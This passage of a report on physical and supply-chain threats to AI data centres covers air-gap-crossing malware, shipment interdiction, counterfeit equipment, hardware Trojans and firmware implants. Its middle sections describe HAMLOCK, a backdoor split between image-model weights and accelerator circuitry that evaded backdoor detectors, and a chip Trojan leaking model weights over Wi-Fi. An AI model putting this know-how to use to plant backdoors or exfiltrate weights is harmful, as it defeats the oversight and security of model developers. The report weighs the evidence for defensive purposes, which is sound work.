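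Every framework was built for espionage. Even Stuxnet fits that description, since SecurityWeek notes that it also collected Siemens project data. The Hacker News (2021) lists operators including Fancy Bear, usually linked to Russian military intelligence, the Equation Group, usually linked to the US National Security Agency, and several groups thought to be Chinese.

ESET's count of 17 frameworks is based on incomplete evidence. ESET had no samples of three of them, which it knew only from leaked CIA documents. Security companies learn of most new malware through reports that their products send back, and isolated computers don't send these reports. According to SecurityWeek, USBStealer dates from 2005, but researchers described it only in 2014. A framework that used something other than a USB drive might be harder still to find. The finding that all 17 used USB drives is therefore strong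 evidence about the attacks that researchers have caught, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

Researchers often have only part of the attack cycle, even for known frameworks. When ESET analysed Ramsay in 2020, it found the component that gathered documents into a hidden folder but not the one that retrieved them, as Schneier noted on his security blog.

Attackers also choose whom to infect on the connected side. Trend Micro (2020) traced the group Tropic Trooper's move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. The group knew the military might check drives on a quarantined computer first, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security. Attackers targeting an AI company could similarly start with a cooling contractor or a firm that repairs its servers.

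### GoldenJackal and its repeated trips

In *Mind the (air) gap*, published in October 2024, ESET described two toolsets used by the espionage group GoldenJackal. The group used the older one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the newer one against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not link the group to any state. A term in the code suggests that the developers may speak Russian, though ESET gives this clue little weight.

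At the embassy, a program called GoldenDealer ran on both sides of the air gap. ESET assumes that a worm, which it never saw, copied itself and GoldenDealer to any drive inserted into an infected computer with internet access. The worm probably disguised itself as a folder so that somebody would open it on the isolated machine. GoldenDealer then recorded details of that machine on the drive. When somebody returned the drive to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the details to the attackers' server, which sent back programs to run. The drive carried these programs to the isolated machine on its next trip, and the copy of GoldenDealer already running there started them without anyone clicking on anything.

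To steal a file this way, GoldenJackal needed drives to cross the air gap at least four times: in with the first infection, out with details of the isolated machine, in with the new programs, and out with the file. Each crossing depended on an employee using a suitable drive. To reduce wasted effort, each copy of GoldenDealer marked the drive, and the program exchanged data only through drives marked on both a connected and an isolated machine.

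Another tool on the connected computer searched every drive for recent documents and for encryption keys, certificates and remote-access settings, which could open further systems. ESET never found the component that copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, and it did not learn how GoldenJackal first broke into either organisation. Those two steps in the account of the embassy attack are therefore inferred, although the purpose of the drive-monitoring code used between them is clear.

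The later toolset divided the work among several computers. Some collected files from USB drives, others distributed them inside the network, and others sent them out through Google Drive or Outlook email. One program ignored files over 20 megabytes unless their names contained words such as "pass", "login" or "key". Another used a list of senders to discard newsletters and press releases from stolen email. The attackers could only have compiled that list after reading the victim's mail for some time. ESET notes that parts of this toolset could be used against isolated systems but were not made specifically for them.

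### Campaigns of 2025 and 2026

North Korea's APT37 group built a newer version of the two-way relay. The security company Zscaler found the campaign, called Ruby Jumper, in December 2025, and *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes how it works. One program hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts that have the same names. Clicking a shortcut on another computer infects that computer. A second program carries commands and stolen data in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin, and can address a command to a particular computer.

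Ruby Jumper brings its own copy of the programming language Ruby, so it doesn't depend on what the isolated computer has installed. The copy is a legitimate program under a false name. On the connected side, the attackers used Zoho WorkDrive, a commercial cloud service, for commands, where their traffic could pass for ordinary office use. The attack's weak point is still that a person has to carry the drive and click. Park names no isolated network that the campaign reached, so the evidence shows only a capability and an apparent intention.

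*Hive0154, también conocido como Mustang Panda* (IBM, 2025) describes SnakeDisk, a China-aligned group's USB worm that runs only on computers in Thailand. IBM suggests that the group may be targeting isolated government systems. However, the worm identifies Thailand from the computer's public internet address, which an isolated computer does not have. SnakeDisk could still infect drives on connected computers for later use on isolated ones, but the location check seems at least as likely to be a way of limiting accidental spread as a sign that the group is targeting isolated systems.

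An incident in 2023 shows why attackers would want such a limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* reports that an employee of a European hospital shared a presentation at a conference in Asia, where a colleague's computer infected his USB drive. He then carried the malware back to the hospital's systems. Investigators linked it to the same Chinese group, which normally concentrates on Southeast Asia.

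Other recent cases confirm that USB worms are still in use but add little about air gaps. *The Return of the USB Worm* (2026), from the USB trade site GetUSB.info, relays a finding by the research team Unit 42 about espionage against a Southeast Asian government organisation. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes a worm whose servers police seized in 2019 and which now distributes newer malware.

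### Whether an air gap is still worth having

In these cases, attackers crossed into some of the best-protected networks in the world, which might suggest that air gaps don't work. Agent.BTZ indicates that the crossing itself can take little effort, since it succeeded mostly because people handled drives carelessly.

Getting something useful from the other side of an air gap takes far more work. Stuxnet's makers used four previously unknown Windows flaws and two stolen signing certificates, and they needed detailed knowledge of the Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them. GoldenJackal wrote tools for individual victims and waited for employees to carry drives back and forth. ESET attributes every malware framework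 it knows of for attacking air-gapped networks to organised groups of the kind that states typically sponsor, though that finding partly reflects which attacks researchers choose to analyse.

The gap also slows attackers down. An intruder on a connected network can correct a failed command within seconds. Across an air gap, each correction can take days, and a one-way framework allows none. Attackers also get less data. The known tools mostly targeted documents and passwords, and a limit of 20 megabytes per file would exclude the weights of any large AI model. A purpose-built tool could copy bigger files, but it would need a large drive and much more time to fill it.

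An air gap helps least with detection. Every crossing leaves traces on removable media that a defender could examine, yet USBStealer went publicly unreported for about nine years and GoldenJackal's embassy tools for five. An intruder can be harder to detect on an isolated network without its own monitoring than on a connected one.

The objection is correct for air gaps whose only protection is the lack of a network connection. It does not justify connecting the network, because that would give attackers a faster route and the USB drives would still be in use. The protection an air gap provides depends mostly on how the operator handles whatever still has to cross it.

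### Controls on what crosses

ESET calls removing or disabling USB ports on every isolated machine the ultimate protection. Where that is impractical, it recommends leaving ports only on the machines that need them, cleaning each drive before it enters the isolated environment, and preventing programs from running directly off the drive. It also advises keeping email off the connected computers. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, also recommends software that detects or blocks copying sensitive data to a drive.

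A scanning kiosk is a separate station where staff check a drive before bringing it in. OPSWAT, which sells such kiosks, argues that air-gapped networks are compromised because people trust removable media by default. A kiosk can catch known malware and suspicious shortcuts, but it may miss new code or data hidden outside the normal file system, and it does not examine the drive's firmware. Because every incoming drive is connected to the kiosk, an infected kiosk could spread malware widely. It is safer to keep the visitor's drive outside and have the kiosk copy only the approved files to a clean drive that belongs to the isolated site.

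Content rebuilding, often sold as content disarm and reconstruction, extracts the permitted text and images from a document and writes them to a new file, leaving out macros, embedded programs and malformed parts. It doesn't need to judge whether the original file is malicious, so it works even against an unknown exploit, unless the exploit attacks the rebuilding software. It can't be used on programs or firmware updates, which have to arrive unchanged to work and are what a data centre most often needs to import. For these, the site has to check the maker's signature and trust the maker. Some AI model files can run code when a computer loads them. Converting them to a format that holds only numbers removes that danger, but doesn't remove a flaw that somebody trained into the model.

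Once staff have finalised a write-once disc, malware on the isolated side can't add stolen files to it for the trip back out. A disc also has no controller chip that could act as a keyboard. It can still carry malware in, and if the isolated machine has a disc burner, malware could write stolen files to a new disc that staff then take out. The site should fit read-only drives and keep or destroy each disc after use.

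A data diode is a network link that can carry data in only one direction, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Malware cannot reverse it by changing a setting. Because the receiver can't report lost data, the sender has to repeat data or add error-correcting information. An inward diode lets updates in and stops stolen files from leaving by that link. It would have blocked GoldenDealer's reports but not Stuxnet's sabotage, which didn't need to send anything back. An outward diode lets a site export its logs without letting commands in, but a thief could hide stolen data in that stream. Installing a diode in each direction creates a two-way connection again, and its safety depends on the software that checks the traffic.

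None of these controls removes malware that has already crossed the air gap. ESET therefore recommends regularly examining the isolated machines. Staff have to do this on site, with tools that have gone through the same controls.

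## Tampering during design, manufacture and delivery

Controls on removable media don't protect against a server that someone altered before delivery. The evidence for this kind of tampering is uneven. Leaked documents, court records and one lethal operation prove that states and criminals alter equipment on its way to the buyer. The best-known claim about servers, that Chinese agents added chips to boards made by the US company Supermicro, is unproven. Researchers have built malicious circuits that work in the laboratory. Most of the worry about AI hardware is about what a supplier could do.

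### Interdiction by the NSA

The clearest evidence of interdiction comes from leaked documents of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Inside TAO*, published by the German magazine Der Spiegel in December 2013, described the agency's hacking unit. When a target ordered a computer or an accessory, the unit could divert the parcel to a secret workshop, where agents opened it, loaded malware or fitted extra hardware, and sent it on to the target.

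Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received NSA documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden, printed an internal NSA account from June 2010 in *No Place to Hide* (2014). The account describes operations on servers and routers being shipped to targets around the world, and photographs show staff opening a Cisco box. The manager who wrote it ranked these operations among the unit's most productive because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. One implant did not contact the agency for several months, so a buyer who monitors a new device for a few weeks may see nothing.

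Der Spiegel's *Shopping for Spy Gear* (2013) described an internal catalogue of implants, about 50 pages long and mostly from around 2008. COTTONMOUTH-I, which the TURNIPSCHOOL cable imitates, was a radio hidden in a USB plug, priced at about $1 million for fifty. Another implant, for Dell servers, attached to a debugging connector on the mainboard. Installing it required removing the board from its case, and the catalogue lists interdiction as the method.

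The NSA would not discuss individual operations, but said its interest in a technology depended on whether foreign intelligence targets used it. Cisco said it did not help any government weaken its products, and its chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations damaged trust in American technology. Cisco later shipped some equipment to addresses with no visible link to the real customer.

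The documents prove that the NSA had these tools and used the method. They don't show how many parcels it opened, and they are now well over ten years old. A delivery for a training cluster may contain thousands of servers, but an attacker would need to alter only a few, and a server intended for the management zone would be more useful to the attacker than most.

### The pager attack in Lebanon

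Interdiction depends on a genuine supplier and a parcel to intercept. Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, went further in Lebanon and became the supplier.

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded. Two-way radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said the Hungarian firm BAC Consulting had made them under licence. The New York Times reported, citing intelligence officers, that BAC was an Israeli front. Two retired Mossad agents later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the radio operation had begun about ten years before the attack and the pager operation in 2022. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of the radios and about 5,000 pagers.

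According to *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* (2024), a Reuters investigation, Hezbollah checked the pagers by running them through airport scanners, which raised no alarm because the explosive was well hidden inside the battery pack. The attackers had also set up web shops and posted in forums so that anyone who looked up the battery would find a plausible product. Some users noticed that the batteries ran down quickly, but Hezbollah did not treat this as a security problem.

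Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed in November 2024 that he had approved the operation. The retired agents described it as a blow against Hezbollah's fighters and their morale. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said it violated international law.

An AI company would be harder to fool this way because it buys its servers from large, well-known manufacturers. But those manufacturers buy batteries, fans and connectors from other companies, and a fake supplier could enter the supply chain more easily there. The pager attack shows that a state can run such a supplier for years, with working products and paying customers.

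### Counterfeit network equipment

Counterfeiters reach many more buyers, though their motive is money. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment through at least 19 companies and multiple Amazon and eBay shops. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme took in more than $100 million, and the equipment ended up in hospitals, schools and the military, including in systems that support combat aircraft. Counterfeiters in China had altered older or discarded devices to pass as newer, more expensive models. Some of the parts they added bypassed Cisco's licence and authenticity checks.

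The prosecutors did not allege espionage. An earlier teardown by the Finnish security company F-Secure, *The Fake Cisco* (2020), found no backdoor in two counterfeit switches. Their owner noticed a problem only when a software update stopped them working. Both switches had extra electronics that bypassed Cisco's authenticity checks, and one appeared to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the startup check.

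These cases are the best evidence that many buyers know little about the equipment they receive. A spy could use the same shops and get past the checks the same way, and would have more reason than a counterfeiter to make sure the product kept working.

### The Supermicro dispute

Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, reported in October 2018 that a Chinese military unit had got subcontractors in China to add a chip hardly bigger than a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards. According to the article, the chip could communicate with the baseboard management controller (BMC) and tamper with the operating system through it. The article said Amazon had found the chip in 2015 while examining servers from Elemental Technologies, which it was about to buy, and that Apple had found it separately. Robertson and Riley relied on 17 unnamed sources and said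 almost 30 companies were affected.

The denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server. Amazon said it had never found any in Supermicro boards, either in Elemental's systems or in its own. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. China's foreign ministry said China was also a victim of supply-chain attacks. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said on the podcast *Risky Business* that he was uneasy because the article so closely matched the theoretical examples he had given the reporter.

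Bloomberg stood by the article and widened the claim in *The Long Hack* (2021), for which Robertson and Riley spoke to more than 50 people. They reported that Pentagon servers had sent data to China in 2010 because of altered startup code, that an infected Supermicro update had led to a breach at Intel in 2014, and that the FBI had warned several companies about an added chip. Two executives said on the record that US officials had briefed them, or companies they advised, about such chips. Supermicro called the 2021 article a mixture of disparate and inaccurate allegations. The NSA said it could not confirm that the Pentagon incident had happened, and Intel said the 2014 incident had not affected its network or data.

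The attack is technically possible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson used a bulkier prototype to show that a component placed between a Supermicro board's BMC and its memory chip could change the firmware the BMC loads. His demonstration counters the objection that so small a chip could do no harm, but it is not evidence that anyone installed one.

A single altered board would largely settle the dispute. An independent laboratory would need records of who had owned it, X-ray images to compare with Supermicro's design files, and the code from the chip. A second board from the same batch would help, because anyone can solder a chip onto a board after manufacture. Nobody has publicly produced such a board in the eight years since the first article. If almost 30 companies had received them, many must have existed, and plenty of security researchers had a motive to find one. Secrecy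 could partly explain why none has appeared, and a failed search can't prove that no board was altered. But public evidence doesn't prove that a chip was added, and the account of what Amazon and Apple found looks weak against their denials. Supermicro's firmware has had real security flaws, but they don't support the claim about the chip.

### How a hardware Trojan works and why tests miss it

A hardware Trojan is built into a chip that belongs on the board, which makes it harder for an inspector to spot than an extra chip. It usually consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a particular condition, such as a certain number in memory or a certain count of operations. It then activates the payload, which may leak a key, change a result or switch off a protection.

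A dormant Trojan can pass factory tests because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possible number at a rate of a billion a second would take about 585 years.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) discusses other ways to detect a hardware Trojan. Testers can compare a chip's power use, timing or emissions with those of a chip known to be clean, but normal differences between chips may hide a small Trojan. If the factory altered the design, every chip it made contains the Trojan, so testers have no clean chip for comparison. A laboratory can also strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it, but this is slow and expensive, destroys the chip, and works poorly without the original design for comparison.

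*A2* (2016), by Kaiyuan Yang, Matthew Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan, describes a trigger that is very hard to find. Ordinary triggers consist of digital logic, which an inspector might notice. A2 uses a capacitor that takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills up and the payload changes a single bit, which gives an ordinary program the rights of the operating system. If the switching slows down, the charge leaks away and the trigger resets. An attacker activates the trigger by running a program with an unusual sequence of instructions.

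The Michigan team had the Trojan manufactured in a small open-source processor. It worked on the finished chips, and none of the five benchmark programs triggered it by accident. Digital simulation doesn't reveal it, because the simulator treats a wire as either 0 or 1 and ignores the charge that builds up. The attacker needs only the layout files that every chip factory receives, not the original design code, so one employee in the right position might be able to insert the Trojan.

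No one has publicly confirmed a Trojan secretly added to a commercial chip. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites a silicon backdoor in military-grade programmable chips. When researchers reported such a case in 2012, the chips' maker, Microsemi, replied that the researchers had found a factory test function that was switched off in all shipped devices. A maker's own hidden function is concerning, but it differs from a Trojan that an outsider inserted.

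### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between weights and chip

A neural-network backdoor is a change to a model's weights that makes the model give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a secret mark. Some scanning tools can find a backdoor by examining the model. Amgain and colleagues split the backdoor so that the weights hold only half of it.

The researchers used models that classify images, and the mark was a three-by-three-pixel square. They changed the weights of one or three neurons to produce an unusually high output when the square was present. In the accelerator chip, one small circuit monitors that output, and when it detects the high value, a second circuit raises the score of the answer the attacker has chosen. On a clean chip, the same model classifies marked images correctly, so someone who tests the model alone sees nothing wrong.

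The single-neuron version succeeded on 100% of marked images across four datasets, and the three-neuron version on 93% to 100%. Without the malicious chip, the rate never exceeded 0.6%. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than three percentage points. Retraining and pruning the model did not remove the backdoor, and success rates stayed at about 90% or higher.

Two tools that look for backdoored models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected none of the altered ones. They also missed DFBA, a software-only backdoor that Amgain and colleagues used for comparison, so their failure can't be attributed to splitting the backdoor between model and chip. Two other detectors, which examine a model's internal activity, provide better evidence of the split's effect. They separated DFBA's marked images from clean ones almost perfectly in most tests but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK, where the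 highest detection rate was 26.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 27.5%. These detectors examined the model without the malicious chip. With the chip active, two detectors that use only inputs and outputs also performed roughly at chance, though they did little better against DFBA.

The hardware side is less well tested. Amgain and colleagues used commercial design software to estimate that the circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. The circuits added up to 3.4% to the power use of one compact design, and far less to the others. The researchers called the Trojan practically impossible to detect, but they argued this from its small size and did not try any hardware detection method. One of them, Swarup Bhunia, was more hopeful in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. He said that checking the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's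 internal behaviour while it runs could be an effective defence.

### Leaking weights by radio

Barbaza and colleagues at Sorbonne University built a Trojan that steals an AI model's weights. It is designed for chips that contain both an AI accelerator and a radio, such as those in phones or smart cameras. The Trojan reads the weights from the chip's memory and hides one byte in each Wi-Fi frame the device sends. It encodes the byte by slightly weakening some of the frequencies in the opening part of the frame, which receivers use only to detect and synchronise with the signal. The intended receiver still gets its data with no increase in errors, while an attacker within Wi-Fi range can record the differences and reassemble the weights. The Trojan has no trigger, so it leaks continuously.

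It leaks about 3,100 bytes a second on a busy connection, so the largest model in the experiment, at 22 megabytes, takes just under two hours to leak. One pass was enough to recover a model that performed as well as the original when the signal was strong, but with a weak signal the attacker needed nine passes and took a majority vote on each bit. The attacker also has to know the model's architecture in advance.

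Barbaza and colleagues ran the radio channel on real hardware, but their boards had no room for the AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the radio link works, while the connection between accelerator and radio inside one chip is still a design. They also cite a neural network, trained on recordings of earlier covert channels, that detects this channel, though it may miss a new variant.

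### How far these are from a data-centre GPU

| Trojan | Where it worked | Main obstacles in a data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | A small manufactured processor | The attacker needs access at a leading chip factory, and must later run a program on the chosen machine |
| HAMLOCK | Image classifiers, with circuits for custom edge chips | A neuron has no fixed place on the chip, and training keeps changing the weights |
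| Sorbonne Trojan | Two radio boards, with weights supplied from outside | The GPU has no Wi-Fi, and the weights are far too large |

Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs and ordinary processors from their study. In a chip built for one model, the attacker can place the Trojan on the circuit that always computes the chosen neuron. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker must also control the software that assigns work to the hardware. The custom accelerators that Google and Amazon design are closer to HAMLOCK's target than a GPU is, but they too run many models. Bhunia expects the trigger to also work with language models on custom accelerators and is working on such attacks.

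The Sorbonne Trojan would be too slow to steal the weights of a leading AI model, which amount to terabytes according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. At 3,100 bytes a second, leaking one terabyte would take about ten years. A Trojan in a data centre would have to use the network, which is faster but which the operator can monitor.

A2 applies best to GPUs, because they also contain small control processors whose protection depends on a few privileged bits. Getting the Trojan into the chip would be difficult. Very few factories can make advanced GPUs, and an attacker would have to work undetected inside one of them or inside the designer. RAND's OC5 attackers might manage that, but they would have easier options in the many less protected parts around the GPU.

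### Components from China

Data-center components often come from China. The IAPS study, which drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky but adds that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. I-Connect007, a trade publication for the circuit-board industry, argues that even an American-branded server very probably contains boards from China or elsewhere in Asia, though American board makers would gain if that changed.

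The most specific dispute is over optical transceivers, the modules that convert a server's electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables and back. Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, puts the Chinese share of global supply at two thirds. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* gives about 56%, but for manufacturing capacity. On either figure, a large AI cluster would be hard to build without Chinese transceivers.

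In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to block imports of new Chinese data centre models. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?*, which relays the report, US officials fear that Chinese companies could steal data, plant malware or disrupt data centres. The FCC had not announced the measure and could still drop it. China's embassy in Washington called on the US to listen to businesses in both countries and to stop what it considers unfair accusations and sanctions. It said China would respond if the measure seriously harmed Chinese interests.

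The technical argument for the ban is that a modern transceiver has its own processor and firmware, which the maker can update after installation. Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers*, an opinion piece in favour of the ban, says that altered firmware could weaken or cut the links between machines. Such sabotage is plausible. Theft would be harder, because the module would have to pick out useful data from very fast traffic and then send it out of the building. Schuman (2026) reports in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* that consultants disagree about how seriously to take the danger. Nobody has publicly produced a tampered transceiver, so the case for a ban rests on what Chinese makers could do and on the pressure Beijing could put on them.

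A 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI describes an attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The details are redacted, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so readers cannot check the claim. The study also warns that China could delay replacement parts after such an attack, a risk that comes from dependence on Chinese generators and transformers rather than from tampering.

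### Trackers in shipments and the H20 dispute

In August 2025 Reuters reported, in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. Most were in the packaging, but some were inside the servers. The aim was to catch smugglers who were sending the chips to China in breach of US export controls. Reuters relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the practice. Although nothing in the report suggests that the trackers could read data, opening a delivery to hide a device inside a server is much the same as what the NSA did with Cisco's boxes.

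Two weeks earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia over a more serious accusation about the H20, an AI chip that the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. In a statement that TRT World (2025) quotes at length, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents from Nvidia. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) presented this demand as a way to protect Chinese users under the country's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

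The first ground is accurate. A bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill would make manufacturers include technology that shows when chips have been moved illegally, and it leaves room for stronger measures such as remote kill switches. But the bill concerns future chips, so it is not evidence about the H20, and the regulator published no technical proof for its second ground.

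Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer repeated the denial in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which he aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. He also argued that chips should not have such controls, because hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch.

China could prove its accusation by demonstrating a hidden function on a single H20. Nvidia can't disprove it as easily, because tests can't rule out a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Both sides also had other interests at stake, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American chips. The public evidence doesn't support the accusation, but Chinese buyers of American GPUs have the same difficulty ruling out hidden functions as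 American buyers of Chinese transceivers.

### Tenants and contractors in shared data centres

Tampering can also happen after delivery, in data centres where the servers' owner doesn't control who else comes in. In colocation, several companies rent racks in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws.

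Feldman and Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, worry more about physical access than hacking. Local contractors on short assignments constantly swap servers. They, or another tenant, could put a listening device nearby or replace an ordinary component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman think the danger is greater abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for scarce space and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants.

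They name no case in which a tenant or contractor tampered with AI hardware. Their claim that such a person could easily get past keycard doors, cameras and access logs is also a judgement, and the difficulty depends heavily on the building. Tampering would be much harder with a locked cage around the racks and an escort for every contractor than in an open hall. The largest training clusters often fill whole buildings, so they have no neighbouring tenants, but contractors still have access.

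The US government has drafted rules on this problem and then dropped them. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it has effectively been abandoned. The Commerce Department also drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in US data centres, which the Trump administration shelved in early 2026. Shah and Feldman say it did so to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. Neither measure would have applied to the landlord of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, so an American company that rents space there has to find out for itself who the other tenants are.

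## Firmware implants in boot chips, drives and management controllers

A contractor with access to a server can make that access last by changing the firmware already in the machine, which adds no new part for an inspector to notice. An intruder can often do the same over the network without ever entering the building. Researchers have found attackers' implants in hard drives, boot chips and baseboard management controllers (BMCs). No public evidence shows that any of these implants came from a supplier.

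### How a server starts

A server starts its software in a fixed order, and code that runs early can interfere with everything that runs later.

1. **Standby power.** When someone connects the power cable, the BMC starts its own operating system from its own flash memory. The rest of the server is still off.
2. **Boot chip.** When the server switches on, its main processors run the UEFI firmware in the boot chip. This firmware sets up the memory, finds the attached devices and runs drivers, some of which come from add-in cards.
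3. **Boot device.** The firmware works through a list of places to start from, such as a drive, the network or a USB device. On a drive, it looks in a small area called the EFI system partition and runs the boot loader there.
4. **Operating system.** The boot loader copies the kernel, the core of the operating system, into memory and starts it. Security software comes last.

Malicious code in the second or third step can alter the kernel before it runs or switch off its protections. It can also restore a malicious program to the drive each time someone deletes it. Secure boot, which checks signatures during startup, blocks some of these changes.

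Replacing a computer's drive removes some UEFI implants. Guo and Tomlinson list the EFI system partition, which is stored on the drive, as a hiding place in addition to the boot chip.

| Where the implant is | After reinstalling the operating system | After replacing the drive | Found in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFI system partition | Often still there, unless the installer wipes that partition too | Gone | BlackLotus |
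| Drive firmware | Still there | Gone | Equation Group |
| Boot chip | Still there | Still there | LoJax, MoonBounce |
| BMC flash memory | Still there | Still there | iLOBleed |

To clean a boot chip, a technician has to overwrite it with good firmware or replace the board. Overwriting it with an external programming device is safer than running an ordinary update, because an implant that is already running could interfere with the update.

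### Implants found on Windows computers

In February 2015 Kaspersky described the hacking tools of the Equation Group. One module rewrote the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands, including Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. The altered firmware survived formatting and could reserve a hidden area of the disk for the attackers. Kaspersky worked out the module's purpose from code it found on infected computers. The company could not check the drives' firmware, because most drives accept a command to write firmware but have no command to read it back. Kaspersky found the module on only a few victims' machines, so the group probably saved it for its most valuable targets.

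LoJax, which ESET reported in September 2018, was the first UEFI implant found in use. ESET attributed it to Fancy Bear. After breaking into a computer, the attackers ran a tool that copied the contents of the boot chip, added a module and wrote the result back. This worked on machines whose makers had not properly set the chip's write protection. At each start, the module reinstalled a small Windows program if it was missing. ESET discovered LoJax while tracking altered copies of LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program, at government organisations in the Balkans and in central and eastern Europe. It confirmed that the attackers had written to at least one victim's boot chip.

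Kaspersky's firmware scanner flagged the MoonBounce implant on a single computer in 2021, and the company published its findings in January 2022. The attackers had altered an existing part of the UEFI firmware, a change that is harder to spot than an added module. The malicious code passed from one stage of start-up to the next in memory and left no trace on the drive. Kaspersky attributed MoonBounce to the Chinese-speaking group APT41 but did not learn how it got into the boot chip.

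BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that runs before the operating system, and it sits in the EFI system partition. Its seller advertised it on criminal forums for $5,000. In March 2023, ESET showed that it could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 computer by exploiting an older flaw. ESET had first noticed a program that BlackLotus used to download other malware, and then found six installers with similar code.

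These cases show how much detection depends on mistakes outside the firmware. Researchers found three of the four implants through ordinary Windows programs that came with them. Only MoonBounce was found by scanning boot chips, which few organisations did. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many implants exist. It is also weak evidence about servers, since all four implants were made for Windows and AI clusters mostly run Linux. An attacker would have to write new code for Linux, but could use the same hiding places.

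### Linux bootkits and a shared UEFI flaw

ESET found the first UEFI bootkit for Linux, Bootkitty, in November 2024. It worked only on a few versions of Ubuntu, and students in a South Korean training programme had made it. In September 2025 ESET described HybridPetya, ransomware with a bootkit that could get past Secure Boot on outdated Windows machines. Someone had uploaded samples to a malware-scanning site that February, but ESET saw no sign of real attacks. Neither has known victims, but both show that people outside intelligence agencies can now build bootkits.

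Many manufacturers base their UEFI firmware on EDK II, a free toolkit. In 2026, TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported that Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google had found a flaw in it that could let a remote attacker run code during start-up. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, has a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

The researchers had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027, but AMI, which makes firmware for many server brands, published a fix that also described the problem. Attackers can study the fix while each manufacturer is still adapting it and delivering new firmware to customers. TechRadar reported no known exploitation. Shared firmware creates a supply-chain problem even when nobody tampers with a product, because a mistake in the code reaches buyers through dozens of brands, and the fix takes months to reach them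 the same way.

### What a BMC can do

Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, says a baseboard management controller (BMC) has almost complete control of a server's memory, power and storage. HPE calls its BMC iLO, and Dell calls its own iDRAC. OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that several makers use.

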